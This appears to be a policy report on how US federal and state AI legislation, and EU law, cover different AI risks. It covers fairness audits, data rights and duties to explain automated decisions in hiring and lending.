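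Much of the collection concerns the government's own work. Of the 684 documents, 415 mention national security and 392 mention other public administration, and about two-thirds of the documents that mention either sector cover it well. Only 93 mention finance and insurance. Real estate, which includes renting, appears in 48 and is covered well in 8. Decisions about loans and housing are standard examples of consequential decisions, where a person most needs reasons and a way to object, yet few federal AI documents deal with finance or real estate.

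The scale measures how much detail a document gives about its measures, not whether it imposes a duty on anyone. Detailed instructions for a pilot programme could score as high as a rule with fines, and a score of 3 might reflect anything from a mandated study to a prohibition. Hung and colleagues also warn that their depth score does not show whether a measure is technically feasible or would work in practice.

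### How reliable the classification is

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot that went on to map more than 950 documents. Before applying the method to the whole archive, the team tested it on six documents. According to CSET, they compared five language models with six human reviewers and picked Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Six documents are enough to choose between models but far too few to measure how often the chosen model makes mistakes on a given risk. About one federal document in 18 mentions misaligned AI, so a set of six may well include none that do.

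The MIT group has found that its model tends to label a document as covering a risk when the document only contains governance vocabulary. This inflates the totals, and it could also change the ranking of risks, because the error is unlikely to affect them all equally. Words such as "oversight", "accountability" and "transparency" appear in all sorts of bills, whereas a bill is unlikely to mention a bioweapon or a self-copying system unless it is about one. I suspect the error inflates the count for transparency more than the count for dangerous capabilities, but nobody has published the error rates.

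An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* told readers to disregard the high ranking of "governance failure", the risk that regulation is inadequate or falls behind, because the model did not interpret the term well enough. Hung and colleagues do report the category, and 107 documents give it good coverage, more than for any other risk. Their scoring rules include a warning, apparently aimed at this mistake, that a document that sets up an oversight body does not count unless it also describes how oversight might fail. It is unknown whether the warning worked. The initiative's overview page says that a systematic validation study is still under way.

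Some of the findings could hold even if the model had scored many documents wrongly. Discrimination would match transparency on good coverage only if the model had wrongly scored a net 35 documents. Other findings are more sensitive to errors. Dangerous capabilities would lose their lead over discrimination if the model had wrongly scored three documents, and raising four of the 38 documents for misaligned AI from a 2 to a 3 would increase its depth figure from 26% to 37%. The low number of mentions of misaligned AI is less sensitive, since it would need 49 more to match discrimination.

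Human coders disagree too. People apply AGORA's own set of 77 tags by hand, and a second person reviews each document. When Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two separate pairs of coders, average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.83, where 1 is perfect. For the worst tag it was only 0.43. Hung and colleagues use the model's scores instead of these tags, so this test doesn't show whether their figures are reliable, but it does suggest how much disagreement to expect on the vaguer concepts.

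### What the archive leaves out

AGORA excludes laws that apply to AI without being about AI. It leaves out the Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, but would include federal guidance on how that act applies to a discriminatory algorithm. The compilers excluded such laws because there is no clear limit to how much older law might apply to AI.

Excluding general law affects some principles more than others. Decades of general law cover discrimination and privacy, and much of it already binds companies that use AI, while far less covers catastrophic risk from AI. Counting only AI documents therefore makes the law look more balanced than it is. Including general law would strengthen the case that legislators protect people better against discrimination than against dangerous AI systems. It would also help explain why discrimination appears in only 87 documents. Supporters of the general-law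 view would say that this low number is appropriate, since Congress doesn't need to prohibit the same conduct twice.

The way AGORA counts documents also favours security topics. Congress passes a huge defence bill every year with AI provisions scattered through it, and AGORA's staff split such bills into separate entries. One defence act can therefore add many documents to the total, while a long bill devoted entirely to AI may add only one. This probably raises the figures for national security, and perhaps for cyberattacks and weapons. It also lowers the share of documents that cover other topics, because a short section on military purchasing is unlikely to mention privacy or human agency.

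Every entry also has equal weight. The Weather Service fellowship counts as much as a major executive order that directs dozens of agencies. Hung and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that later studies find a way to weight documents. Any weighting, including an equal one, involves a judgement about how much each document matters, and the judgement that they all matter equally is not very plausible.

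### The evidence from the states

The federal count leaves out state laws, and AGORA is a poor guide to them because its staff have so far collected state documents ad hoc. They say the selection may not be complete or representative, and they plan to add all newly enacted state laws on AI.

DePaula and colleagues counted state laws directly and found 79 AI laws from 2024, against 68 from the previous five years. The 2024 total is almost six times the earlier annual rate. Any study of state AI law that stops at 2023 therefore covers less than half of the laws enacted by the end of 2024.

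Bills are a poor substitute for statutes because most bills fail. In a count from Virginia Commonwealth University, 142 of 888 state AI bills passed, or 16%. A principle could therefore appear in more than 80% of the bills and in no statute. A principle that is rare among bills could also be common among statutes, if the few bills that contain it tend to pass. Bill counts mostly measure what legislators wanted to be seen proposing, but advocates on every side quote them because they are larger than counts of statutes.

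Only 12% of the state AI laws in Hayden's count placed specific rules on developers or deployers, so even a total of statutes is a poor measure of companies' duties. His figure for consumer-protection laws shows that states have been active on familiar harms, but the category is too broad to separate fairness from privacy or deception. The state totals therefore neither confirm nor contradict the federal pattern, and finding out which principles the states have enacted requires reading the statutes.

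### How coverage compares with expert priorities

A low count is a problem only if the risk deserves more attention. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 specialists in AI risk, from 37 countries, to judge the same 24 risks that the MIT group used to classify documents. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

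For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. The figures below are for a scenario in which governments and companies add no new safeguards specific to AI. The last two columns are the federal counts by Hung and colleagues.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 | Federal mentions | Good coverage |
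|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 123 | 40 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 251 | 41 |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 112 | 48 |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 21 | 1 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 91 | 25 |

The experts rated these five risks the most severe, and neither privacy nor discrimination is among them. Federal documents mention four of the five more often than discrimination. The exception is concentration of power, which is not the main topic of either side in the dispute over fairness and catastrophe. Misaligned AI is not in the top five, but the experts gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophic harm, similar to competitive dynamics. Federal documents mention it 38 times, compared with 251 for competitive dynamics. Among the risks that frontier laws are meant to address, this is the clearest mismatch between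 the experts' ratings and federal attention.

The survey defines catastrophe more broadly than most discussions of frontier AI do. Its definition includes more than a million deaths, but also financial losses above $100 billion and severe damage to things such as democracy or privacy. By this definition, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, and above 5% for all 24 even if governments and companies made cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Because the experts rated nearly every risk as potentially catastrophic, the survey is of limited help in deciding what to regulate first. The top five scores also differ by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, so their order means very little.

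The probabilities may be too high. Some of the experts nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. Each expert also rated only the risks in their own field, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme events much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. These biases affect the absolute numbers more than the comparison between risks, though they could distort the comparison too if specialists in one field are more alarmed than specialists in another.

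When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, they spread their votes widely, and cyberattacks and weapons came first with only 27%. Overreliance on AI, which is closely related to human autonomy, came eighth, although it ranked twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may care about something the severity scale does not capture well. That seems plausible, because a gradual loss of independent judgement causes no deaths or obvious financial loss. A legislature that ranks risks by casualties or dollars will tend to put it near the bottom too.

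The experts agreed more about who should act. They held developers of general-purpose AI and public authorities most responsible for nearly all the risks. They judged users and the wider public the most vulnerable and gave them moderate responsibility at most. A legal duty on developers fits this view better than an individual right to contest a decision, which relies on the affected person to act. But the survey did not cover which measures would succeed, so it doesn't support any particular statute.

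### A smaller count that looks at enforcement

Covi Franklin's *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (2026) tries to measure whether anyone can enforce the rules, which the federal count leaves out. It scores 21 prominent documents on 29 types of risk. A document gets 0 if it ignores a risk, 1 if it refers to it, 2 if it contains some provisions to reduce it and 3 if it adds a means of enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Franklin concludes that enforcement hardly exists and that economic and social risks go almost entirely unaddressed. The second conclusion matches the federal figures on concentration of power and the devaluation of work.

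The scale is better than one that rewards detail alone, but the evidence has other weaknesses. One person chose and scored all 21 documents, which include the EU AI Act, a voluntary US risk framework, a diplomatic declaration and one company's safety policy. Only some of these could have contained penalties. The average is also misleading. A document with full marks on 6 of the 29 risks and zero on the rest would average 0.62, almost exactly the reported figure, but could be an excellent law on those six subjects. The scores are more useful for finding risks that every document neglects than for judging AI law as a whole.

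### What data would settle the question

Much of the uncertainty comes from how researchers have sorted the data, and they could remove some of it with little work. AGORA already marks documents that apply mainly to the government or mainly to the private sector. Hung and colleagues could republish their table using only enacted documents that bind private companies, which would show whether the good coverage of dangerous capabilities comes from laws or from failed bills. The numbers might be very small, but that would also be useful to know.

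Present counts cannot show whether explanation rights are scarce in statutes because legislators propose few of them, because those bills fail more often, or both. To find out, researchers would need every AI bill from Congress and the state legislatures over the same sessions, with a record of which ones passed, so that they could calculate a passage rate for each principle. Suppose that 200 bills protected privacy and 40 passed, while 50 required explanations and 2 passed. The rates would be 20% and 4%, and both causes would contribute to the shortage. If both rates were 20%, the whole difference would come from what legislators propose.

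The coding would also have to be finer. Explanations to individuals, access to a model's inner workings and general disclosure need separate codes, as do a say in one's own case, protection from manipulation and human control of systems. Coders should also record each provision's legal form, whom it binds and the penalty for a breach. Two people should independently code at least a large sample and publish their agreement for each code, because a high average can hide low agreement on the concepts in dispute. A language model could code the rest if someone had measured its errors on both rare and common subjects.

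Coders could make the results easier to interpret in two ways. They could link each AI provision to any older law that already covers the same conduct, which would show whether a gap in AI legislation leaves people unprotected. They could also compare each bill as introduced with the version that passed. If legislators regularly removed duties to explain decisions, or limits on dangerous systems, while keeping the provisions on bias and personal data, that would be much better evidence of crowding out than any count.

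## Fairness and data rights in enacted law

Counting documents cannot show whether a principle protects anyone. To do that, a law has to define a wrong and whom it covers, put a duty on someone and give someone else the power to act on a breach. Laws on discrimination and personal data did all of this before any legislature wrote a statute on AI, so they are a useful standard for judging how the law treats explainability, human autonomy and catastrophic risk.

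### What AI laws borrow

US civil rights law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means harming a protected group through a practice that looks neutral, such as a height requirement that excludes more women than men. An employer can defend the practice by proving that it is necessary for the job, but loses if a less discriminatory practice would work as well. Disparate impact matters for AI because a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

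Data protection law instead prohibits handling information about an identifiable person without a legal basis or in violation of that person's rights. The person does not have to show that anyone else was treated better.

State legislators borrowed from both civil rights law and the GDPR. Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), in *U.S. State AI Legislation*, reviewed bills from 2023 and 2024 for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Most bills covered areas that civil rights law already protects, such as employment, education, housing and financial services. Almost all of them used wording inspired by the GDPR, about "legal or similarly significant effects", to define which decisions in those areas were important enough to regulate. Courts have spent years interpreting these borrowed terms, and often an agency already handles complaints.

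| Law | Who owes what | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers must publish a yearly bias audit and notify candidates | City consumer and worker agency | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | Employers must not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and must tell employees they use it | State human rights department | In force since January 2026 |
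| Colorado, SB 24-205 | Developers and deployers owed consumers reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Attorney general | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Deployers owe consumers notices, correction of data and a chance of human review | Attorney general | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
| GDPR | Organisations owe people access to their data, correction and deletion | Data protection authorities and courts | In force since May 2018 |
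| California, automated decision rules | Businesses owe consumers notice, information and a way to opt out | State privacy agency and attorney general | Compliance due from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Providers must check the data behind high-risk systems for bias | National authorities | Applies from December 2027 |

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 of 2021 covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. The employer, not the company that sold the tool, must then have an independent auditor test it every year.

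The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Its impact ratio is

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 120 men and 78 women. The selection rates are 30% and 26%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.26 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.87. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

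Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of disparate impact. Local Law 144 sets no such threshold, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms in its guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law requires no specific action after a bad result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, though it might well be breaching anti-discrimination law. The department sends discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

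Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found only 18 posted audits and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool "substantially assists" them. A company can say that its recruiters give other criteria equal weight, and outsiders cannot check.

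For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex. These results are compatible with the Wright study's finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. Both samples probably make the tools look better than they are, because an employer with bad results has a reason to decide that the law does not apply to it.

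Missing data is a bigger problem than the low ratios. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditors left them out of the calculation. In the example above, suppose another 60 applicants did not state their sex. If all 60 were women and the tool rejected every one, the selection rate for women would be 78 out of 360 and the impact ratio would fall to 0.72. If the tool advanced all 60, women would have the higher selection rate and the impact ratio for men would be about 0.78. Gerchick and colleagues did a similar calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. The city forbids auditors to fill the gap with inferred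 demographic data.

Some audits were worthless for other reasons. More than half reported a ratio above 1, which the city's formula makes impossible. Some used randomly generated scores instead of real applicants' scores. Others pooled data from several employers, so a reader could not tell how the tool treated applicants at the company that posted the audit.

The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", DLA Piper reports. City staff had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% never reached the right department. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from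 the FTC, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement across the department's work. The law allows penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, so imposing them could change employers' behaviour quickly.

### Illinois changes its civil rights act

Illinois added its rule on AI in employment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, which already protected workers from discrimination. Since January 2026, an employer commits a civil rights violation if it uses AI in a covered employment decision and the AI has the effect of discriminating against a protected class, whether or not the employer intended it. The amendment also bans using zip codes as a stand-in for protected classes, because neighbourhoods in the United States often differ by race.

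Illinois protects workers more strongly than New York City does because it prohibits employers from using discriminatory tools, while New York's Local Law 144 only requires them to audit their tools and give notice. Illinois workers can also use the Human Rights Act's existing complaints procedure.

The duty to notify employees is less settled. The amendment leaves the timing and content of notices to the state's human rights department, whose rules were still in draft in June 2026, according to the National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The amendment has been in force for less than a year and does not require employers to publish figures, so outsiders will find compliance harder to study than in New York.

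### Colorado's act, from passage to repeal

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in consequential decisions, even before anyone had complained. Deployers would also have had to run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their systems.

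Companies objected to the breadth and cost of Colorado's 2024 AI law from the start. Legislators moved its start date from February to June 2026. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the original was "pretty aggressive" and that he was perhaps "a little bit ahead of my time" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

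The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the duty to prevent discrimination. Businesses must tell people that an automated tool will influence a consequential decision. If the decision goes against someone, the business must describe the tool's role within 30 days and explain how to correct wrong data or ask for human review. Businesses must also keep records for three years. The bill exempts insurers that comply with an older Colorado law on algorithms, but only in their insurance business. It also exempts most health-care organisations, except when they act as employers.

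Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. He must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he sues, but he can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, on the assumption that the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days a week, to cover every lender, landlord, employer and school in the state that uses such a tool.

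Colorado kept some fairness protections in law. The new act confirms that people can sue developers as well as deployers under the state's existing anti-discrimination law when an automated tool influenced the decision. Courts must divide liability according to each company's fault, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended. A contract that shifts the cost of one company's discrimination to the other is void. This could matter a good deal to software companies, which often use contracts to pass such costs to customers.

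The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The attorney general must adopt detailed rules on notices, correction and review by the same date. As of December 2026, more than two and a half years after Colorado passed its original law, no company in the state has had to comply with either version.

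### Rights over personal data

The GDPR is the most complete example of a principle written into law. An organisation needs one of six legal bases, such as consent or a contract, to use personal data. People can demand a copy of their data, have mistakes corrected and, in many cases, have the data deleted or stop its use. The organisation normally has one month to respond. If it refuses, people can complain to a data protection authority free of charge or go to court for compensation. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

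These rights cover AI without mentioning it, but they are hard to apply to some AI systems. A company can delete a customer's record from a database fairly easily, but removing what a trained model has learned from that record is much harder.

Heavy fines also do little against a company with no offices or assets in the EU. Clearview AI, one such company based in the US, built a facial-recognition database from photographs it had copied from the web. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022. The Dutch authority added a fine of €30.5 million in 2024 and complained that the company did not seem to have changed its conduct.

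California took a similar approach in its rules on automated decision-making technology. The state's privacy agency wrote them under an existing privacy statute, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, according to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026). The rules cover decisions on jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. Before using a tool for such a decision, a business must tell people about it and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. People can also ask how the tool reached its result. They cannot sue over a breach, so they depend on the agency or the attorney general to enforce the rules.

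Article 10 of the EU AI Act governs the data that providers use to train and test high-risk systems. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Providers must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent or reduce them. A company that trains a hiring model mainly on past male employees would have to identify this imbalance and address it before selling the model.

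The Article 10 duty protects job applicants, but the provider does not owe it to them directly. An applicant can complain to a national authority but has no claim for compensation under the AI Act. Nobody can yet measure compliance, because the Omnibus postponed it along with the other high-risk duties.

Fairness and privacy also conflict here. An auditor needs to know applicants' race to calculate an impact ratio by race, but the GDPR treats race as sensitive data and heavily restricts its use. Article 10 of the EU AI Act, as enacted in 2024, let providers process such data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. New York City has no equivalent provision, and the audits its law requires have gaps where applicants do not supply the data needed to calculate fairness figures.

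### How far the protection goes

AI statutes protect fairness less than its popularity suggests. The New York City Public Advocate, an elected official who monitors the city government, found in *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) that enacted AI law across the country "remains limited in number and reach". Rice and colleagues name six state bills from 2024 that would have regulated "high-risk" AI or automated decision tools. Only Colorado's had become law when they wrote, and legislators repealed it before it took effect.

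Narrow definitions also weaken the laws that survive. Rice and colleagues record that California's privacy agency first proposed to cover any tool that "facilitates" a human decision, but had changed this to "substantially facilitates" by 2024. The final rules cover only tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Companies had argued that a broad definition would cover spreadsheets and calculators. Civil rights groups replied that a narrow one would let a company avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever the tool recommends. Both objections are reasonable, but the second is more serious, because lawmakers can exempt calculators by name, as Colorado's new act does.

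These laws also do not settle what a fair result is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) sets out six definitions of fairness, and a system that meets one can fail another. For example, a lender might have two groups of 100 loan applicants, with 60 people in the first and 40 in the second who would repay. A model that made no mistakes in either group would approve exactly those people, but its impact ratio would be 40 ÷ 60, or 0.67. To reach 0.8, the lender would have to approve eight people in the second group who will default, or refuse ten in the first who would repay.

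New York City specifies a ratio for measuring bias but does not set a passing score. Illinois prohibits discriminatory effects without specifying how large they must be, and Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers to look for bias without specifying how to measure it. This flexibility is partly sensible, since the right measure for a hiring tool may be wrong for a loan or a medical test. Disparate-impact law has always left room for such judgements, with courts considering whether the employer had a good reason and a less harmful option. But these statutes give companies little help in determining in advance whether their models are lawful.

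### Whether civil rights law fills the gaps

Supporters of the general-law view can accept all of this and reply that discrimination was already illegal. They are largely right about the prohibition. Derek Mobley said that software from the company Workday had helped to get him rejected for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him pursue an age-discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, and he did not need an AI statute to do so.

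The reply depends on someone enforcing the older law, but the federal government has pulled back from disparate impact, the part of that law that matters most for AI. In April 2025 President Trump ordered all agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In December the Justice Department issued a rule that removed disparate-impact liability for organisations that receive federal funding, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. The order cannot repeal the Civil Rights Act, which still lets workers bring disparate-impact claims themselves. In New York, by contrast, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment in December that writes disparate impact into the state's human rights law.

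Workers are poorly placed to replace a federal agency in enforcing civil rights law. An agency can demand an employer's records and compare thousands of applicants, while a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection. Published audits could give her some of the missing evidence, which is the best argument for adding AI statutes to civil rights law. New York City's audits rarely provide it, because many leave out applicants whose race or sex is unknown, and some combine the employer's results with those of other employers.

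## Does the law require explanations or only disclosure?

A job applicant who suspects discrimination, or a simple mistake in her records, first needs to know why the employer rejected her. Many transparency laws never require anyone to tell her. Counts of legislation tend to merge four duties that help different people:

- Notice that AI is in use. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires this for chatbots, and Illinois requires it of employers.
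- Publication of facts about a system, such as its training data or test results. New York City's bias audits are an example.
- Reasons for a decision, given to the person it affects. Lenders in the United States have owed these to rejected applicants since the 1970s.
- Inspection of a model's workings, usually by a regulator or auditor. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code.

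Notice and publication are disclosure duties, and only the duty to give reasons provides explainability. Inspection can help with interpretability but does not guarantee it, because an inspector may see every number in a model without knowing what they do. The 163 federal documents that mention a lack of transparency or interpretability could contain any of the four duties.

### Reasons under EU law

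Articles 13, 14 and 15 of the GDPR require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decisions that Article 22 restricts, which are consequential decisions made without human involvement. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data directly from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks what data it holds.

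Lawyers argued for years about what the GDPR means by "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Only a recital mentions an explanation of the decision reached, and recitals create no duties. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi therefore argued in 2017 that the GDPR entitled people to a general description of how a system works, but not to the reasons for their own result. Two rulings by the EU's highest court have since settled much of the argument in favour of the people affected.

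The SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 dealt with who has to explain. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score to a bank, which refused a loan. The agency said it had only calculated a number and the bank had made the decision. If so, the agency owed no information about its logic, and the bank could not supply information it had never received. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The law firm Arthur Cox points out that the ruling did not determine how much the agency must then reveal.

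An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the credit company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her an algorithm does not meet this standard, but telling her how much the result would have changed with different data may, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*.

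According to the legal news service Mondaq, a company must explain the profile it actually used, even if it showed the customer a different one. A plausible account of how such systems usually work is therefore not enough. The company also cannot refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. It must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The GDPR still leaves a large gap. If a bank employee actually makes the decision and treats an automated score as one consideration among several, Article 22 does not apply, and generally neither does the duty to explain the logic behind the score. The AI Act fills part of this gap. Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", even if a human made the final choice. The decision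 must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers, such as the bank, can interpret the output, and to supply instructions. This may make it easier for the bank to give reasons, but it gives the applicant no claim of her own. The AI Omnibus postponed Article 13 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the postponed rules about which systems count as high-risk, so people probably cannot rely on it before then either.

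The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, also protects loan applicants. Whenever a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment and a human review of it. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages.

### Reasons under US credit law

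Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 to require US lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B, which implements the act, normally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses credit must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It cannot just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

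These rules apply whether a clerk, a scorecard or a neural network made the decision, which supports the general-law view. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer lending, said in 2022 that the rules had no exception for complex algorithms. A lender that cannot work out why its model refused someone therefore cannot lawfully use the model for that decision.

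The reasons can be very brief. The regulation's official commentary says that more than four are unlikely to help, and that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can write "length of employment" without saying that she had been in her job for too short a time. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to give the applicant the credit score it used and the main factors behind that score, name the agency that supplied the report, and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes.

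Federal law requires far less explanation outside lending. An employer that rejects someone because of a background report must give her a copy of the report, but no general federal statute requires it to explain the rejection.

### What a refused applicant would learn

Suppose a lender scores applicants on four factors and approves anyone with at least 200 points. One applicant spends 45% of her income on debt repayments. She scores 140, and the system refuses her automatically.

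| Factor | Her points | Average of applicants who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts relative to income | 20 | 55 | 50 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Recent credit applications | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| Payment history | 80 | 75 | 90 |
| Total | 140 | 200 | 230 |

The commentary to Regulation B accepts two ways of picking the principal reasons. A lender may compare the applicant with those who just passed. She is furthest below them on debts, by 35 points, followed by time in her job, by 20. The lender may instead compare her with all applicants. She is then furthest below on time in her job, by 35 points, followed by debts, by 30.

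Both notices would be lawful and accurate, yet they point her towards different remedies. If time in a job could earn at most 60 points, even the maximum would bring her to only 185, and she would fail again. If repayments took only 25% of her income and this earned her 80 points for debts, she would reach exactly 200. A US lender does not have to tell her this. In the EU, the court in the Dun & Bradstreet case suggested a statement of this kind.

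| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Which refusals count | Automated decisions under the GDPR; any assessment with automated processing under the credit directive | All, whoever or whatever decides |
| How she gets reasons | She asks for them | With the refusal, or by asking |
| Content | Which data the lender used and how they led to the result | The principal factors, without saying how they counted |
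| Her score | Yes, as personal data about her | Yes, if the lender used a credit score |
| Human review | Yes, if she asks | No general right |

A loan applicant in the EU can learn more than one in the US, but only if she knows she can ask. In the US, more applicants receive information, but they receive less of it. Neither system requires the lender to publish anything about the model's accuracy or its effect on different groups, so an applicant could get a good explanation and still not know whether the model is biased.

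### Colorado's reasons and South Korea's plans

Colorado's 2024 act would have extended a duty to give "principal reasons" beyond lending to jobs, housing and other consequential decisions. The 2026 act that replaced it instead requires a business to describe an adverse decision and the role its automated tool played in it, but does not expressly require reasons. An employee who reviews the decision must have access to the principal factors behind the tool's output, but the rejected applicant may never see them.

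The Colorado Department of Law then proposed restoring the requirement to give reasons by regulation. Its August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require businesses to give the principal reasons "with specificity". A business that relied on an inference or a score would have to disclose it and identify the data behind it. In one example, a landlord who asks for a larger deposit has to tell the tenant that a system scored her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100, based on her rental history and credit score. Other examples are less demanding. The draft accepts "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough, which is hardly more than federal credit law requires.

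A business would break the August rules if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026). The employment law firm Fisher Phillips (2026) told employers that they would be unable to use a tool for employment decisions in Colorado if its vendor could not supply reasons for an individual output. That would put pressure on vendors to supply reasons even when they have no direct duty to the applicant.

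According to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the October draft kept the duty to give reasons and added that employers would have to identify any factor that automatically disqualified an applicant and say what was missing from an incomplete application. The draft also presumed that a tool had influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its result and reached the same one. California's right to ask how a tool reached its result applies much more narrowly. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the rules do not apply if a human who understands the output reviews it and has authority to change the decision.

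Colorado adopted final rules on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) summarises their provisions on notices, correction and human review but does not mention principal reasons. The statute does not expressly require reasons, so any duty to give them depends on whether the final rules kept the October wording. Nobody can enforce the duty yet. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from adoption to ask a federal court to block the act, and the attorney general must wait until 14 days after the court rules on that request to enforce it.

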